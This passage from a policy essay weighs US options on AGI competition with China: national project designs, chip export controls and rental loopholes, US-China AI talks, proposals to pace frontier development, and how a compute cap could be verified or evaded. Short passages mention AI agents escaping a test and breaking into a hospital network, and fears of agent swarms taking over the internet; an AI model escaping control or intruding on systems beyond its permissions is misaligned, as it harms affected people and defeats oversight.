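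The project could also have a more limited goal. Barnett and Scher suggest choosing a specific strategic capability in advance and building AI no more intelligent than that capability requires. For example, AI that could replace ordinary workers might bring a large economic advantage without an intelligence explosion. A goal like that would at least make it clear when the project was finished.

### Four designs

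The government could take over AGI development entirely, pay several companies to do it, share a project with allies, or leave development to companies under public supervision. The table compares these designs, assuming that each is reasonably well run.

| Design | Speed | Security | Safety | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government project | Pooled chips help; bureaucracy and fewer rival ideas hurt | Strongest protection, most attractive target | One authority can pause, but may not want to | Highest |
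| Contracts with several companies | Near today's pace, faster if power or chips are short | Strong if contracts require it | Depends on the terms; companies still compete | Medium |
| Joint project with allies | Slow to set up | More resources, more people to spy on | More governments can object | Lower, if allies have real vetoes |
| Private development under oversight | Near today's pace, minus delays for review | Weak unless the law sets standards | Depends on the regulator's powers | Medium, mostly with executives |

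Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk of AI taking over is under 10%. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk that someone seizes power, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 10% should reject the merger, because it would lower that risk by two points and raise the other by three. If they put it at 40%, the merger would lower it by eight points, so they should accept. Forethought also doubts that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much, since China would probably speed up in response.

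The paper puts more weight on how well the government designs a project than on how many projects there are, and it describes some compromises. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much stronger model. A third option would require the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, no developer could stay more than about a year ahead of the others, but each sale would create another copy of the weights that spies could steal.

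Contracts with several companies look like the best of the four options for a government that mainly fears theft and shortages. They can include strict security rules and still leave several groups able to check one another's systems. They help less if the government mainly fears a reckless race between those companies, in which case it would also need common limits on all of them.

A joint project could give foreign governments a veto over its most dangerous decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how several governments might develop AGI together, though the group calls most of the series work in progress and does not plan to continue it. Britain had such a veto over the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent.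 Britain formally gave its consent in July 1945. The agreement was secret, and leading senators learned of it only in 1947. They were furious that a foreign government had a say over American weapons, and by January 1948 Britain had given up its veto. An ally's veto over an AGI project would be more secure in a treaty that the Senate had openly approved.

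## Other ways to act on the same worry

Washington does not need a national AGI programme to respond to the fear that China will gain a dangerous advantage in AI. It can hold back China's AI development, get more use out of the AI that American companies have already built, talk to Beijing, or help to slow the riskiest work. Some of these efforts began in 2022, so there is more evidence about them than about a crash programme.

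### Chip controls and their leaks

Export controls deny China the chips it would need to catch up. They cost the government little, and American chipmakers bear most of the cost through lost sales. So far, each new control has worked for a time before someone found a way around it.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China that exceeded limits on computing power and data exchange speed. Nvidia soon designed a version for China that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of those chips to train the base model behind its success of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the department replaced the test of data exchange speed in October 2023 with one based on computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, because buyers had been sending chips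 to China through other places.

Chinese companies then rented the computing power of chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it was unclear whether this included renting out a chip's computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

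The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this rental trade. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Chips that are already installed can also need a licence if their use changes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing power that someone else uses to train a model for a Chinese company, which closes an obvious loophole, and existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence.

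The limit is tight for large training runs. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need about 19 months to match the estimated compute behind Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work for separate experiments, but poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. It now says it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

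Enforcement is also slow. Two senators want to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, because Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. A smuggled chip can help train several generations of models in that time.

The administration has loosened restrictions on direct chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% going to the US government. In response, a House committee voted 42–2 in January for a bill that would let Congress block licences for such sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the bill would limit the president's freedom to act. In late November, before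 Trump's announcement, senators were trying to use the annual defence bill to ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, but the House version had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

Controls have probably delayed China, as Moonshot's own forecast of slower releases suggests. But they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, and they invite retaliation. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the rental rule. Two weeks later, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), it announced export controls on some robots, with limits on certain AI products reportedly to follow. Beijing may have planned these measures anyway.

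### Faster adoption at home

If Jeffrey Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, the government should help ordinary firms, hospitals and public offices use AI well. Since 1914 Congress has helped pay for advisers who teach farmers new methods, and since 1988 a smaller federal network has advised manufacturers, at a cost of about $175 million in 2024. A similar service for AI could have many times that budget and still cost far less than a crash programme.

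The evidence for this approach is mostly historical, and nobody has shown how much an advisory service would speed up the use of AI. Adoption also needs data centres, which voters from both parties opposed in the November midterms. Trump advised communities, "Make them pay your community, but take advantage", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

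Adopting AI is a good response if China hopes to win through factories and cheap models. It would give little protection if a rival built ASI and it proved decisive. Adopting AI quickly would also put it into power grids and hospitals while developers are still learning how it fails.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had adopted Trump's term. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

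The leaders gave different accounts of slowing down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News reported that Trump told reporters afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". This last claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier one that China wanted to leave AI as it was.

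An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a group of American AI agents got out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital network. Officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning, with technical details they could check, would give them a reason to wait. Both sides would risk little, since neither would have to reveal how it builds its models.

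However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it in several later crises. But a channel helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

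Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that after the meeting the two sides had still agreed to the incident channel only in principle and had not decided its scope.

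The main new result, according to Bessent, was an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an inspector looking at a drone cannot tell whether it will wait for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that step overnight.

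Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. The day before, he had told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he wants a private arrangement with Xi and no international body. He and Xi are due to meet next in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and AI rules are reportedly on the agenda.

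### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development. The term spread after 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) points out that they wanted the option of slowing down and did not ask anyone to do so yet.

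They wanted the government's help because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Even Sam Altman, who had long favoured moving fast, said after the Hugging Face break-in that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself.

Dario Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies coordinate limits on the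 pace of progress and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, and a regulator could block a dangerous release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

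The speed limit is the most original part of the plan. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. The rule would slow development much more in an intelligence explosion than at an ordinary pace. A 90-day wait would lengthen a one-year development cycle by about a quarter, but if AI had cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would make it four times as long.

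Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, since he thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead.

The White House has taken a lighter approach with its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, published in the autumn. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his evaluators. A voluntary accord is quick to agree and needs no vote in Congress. But a company can drop its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February when it replaced its commitment to pause. Amodei now says only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

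Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a fuller version of the complaint. He argued that the leading laboratories can afford many lawyers, and that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The first point is reasonable but incomplete, since rules aimed at frontier laboratories would spare most small companies until they got close to the frontier. The second is more serious, because a president who can dismiss the regulators could use them to punish a company he dislikes.

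Supporters of pacing say the United States could slow down without losing its lead because Chinese developers depend on following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow.

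Suppose American laboratories start seven months ahead and work at half their usual pace for a year. If Chinese developers could advance only by copying, they would still be seven months behind at the end, although each month would now represent half as much progress. If they kept up their old pace without copying, they would cut the lead to one month. ChinaTalk expects a result in between, with the United States losing part of its lead but probably not all of it.

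ChinaTalk is more optimistic about not releasing finished models, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. But the laboratories could still use those models to build the next ones, so withholding them would not slow the part of the work that worries Amodei most.

Trump rejects pacing because he thinks a leader should keep pulling ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. He has also long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. He has a point, because the United States would have to risk its lead to find out how fast Chinese developers move on their own. Qian thinks American reluctance to slow down is partly psychological, because Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

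### How rivals could check a limit

A verified agreement with China would remove much of this guesswork. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" before anyone decides to use it. It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Their plan ends in an international halt, and they rate the risks of war, misuse and losing control under it as low. They admit that the plan would be difficult to set up and would delay the benefits of AI, and that the halt could last decades.

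A cap on the size of a training run would be the simplest limit to check, because large runs need equipment that inspectors can count. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could carry out 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and would draw around 43 megawatts with cooling. Only a few companies make such chips, so inspectors could compare factory and sales records with the chips in declared data centres. Electricity records and heat would help reveal undeclared centres.

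Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips had been doing, since the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors should be able to detect a false record this way, but the method requires chips that their owner cannot tamper with and a way to protect trade secrets.

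The history of arms control is somewhat encouraging. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors beside an American one. New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year. Negotiators have also limited treaties to what they could check. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

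Parts of a verification system for AI already exist. Satellites can find large data centres, and Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in. The November chip rule requires data centres to investigate who their customers are. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a laboratory. However, the company redacted much of what METR found, and a Chinese inspector would presumably see less. But there is no trusted count of Chinese-made chips, no inspectorate and no proven way to check what a chip has computed without exposing secrets.

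There is also no agreement for such a system to enforce. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. Xi has proposed a world AI organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, while Washington has rejected regulation by international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

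### The case against relying on an agreement

Sceptics have reason to expect China to cheat, since other countries have secretly broken arms treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned the details only after a scientist defected in 1989. Inspections can also miss violations. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 war.

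Computing may be easier to hide than uranium. A government willing to wait 1,000 days instead of 100 could carry out the 10²⁶-operation run in an ordinary factory, with 2,900 chips and a little over four megawatts of power. It could use smuggled chips or undeclared domestic ones.

Better algorithms would make it easier every year to hide a training run. The table shows what it would take to train the same model if algorithms became six times as efficient each year.

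| Years after the limit starts | Operations needed | H100s running for 100 days | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 43 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.2 |

After two years, a training run would need only slightly more chips than the November rule lets a Chinese company rent from one data centre without a licence. The cap might also fail to cover the best models from the start, because Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models.

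China could also use an agreement to catch up. If both countries stopped at the American level, China would need only a few months of copying to reach it. It would learn from shared testing methods, and might offer a limit on AI in exchange for looser chip controls. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, quoted in The Siasat Daily, says China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit". On this view, the United States would keep to the agreement, but China would do so only until Huawei had enough chips.

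Supporters of an agreement have good answers to some of these objections. As in the trust dilemma, imperfect inspections could be enough if the other side could resume work before a cheater gained much. A small hidden project would also progress slowly if it had no new American advances to copy. Washington could refuse to trade away its chip controls, and it tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting without stopping the talks.

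Algorithmic progress is a harder problem. Negotiators could lower the cap every year to offset it, but after three years, enforcing the cap would require monitoring every cluster of 130 chips, and universities and ordinary companies own many clusters of that size. A cap on training compute could therefore provide a few years for safety research, but not a permanent limit.

An equal cap would also end the United States' lead in models. That is a good reason for someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance to refuse it, but the lead may be worth giving up for someone who mainly fears that neither government could control the result.
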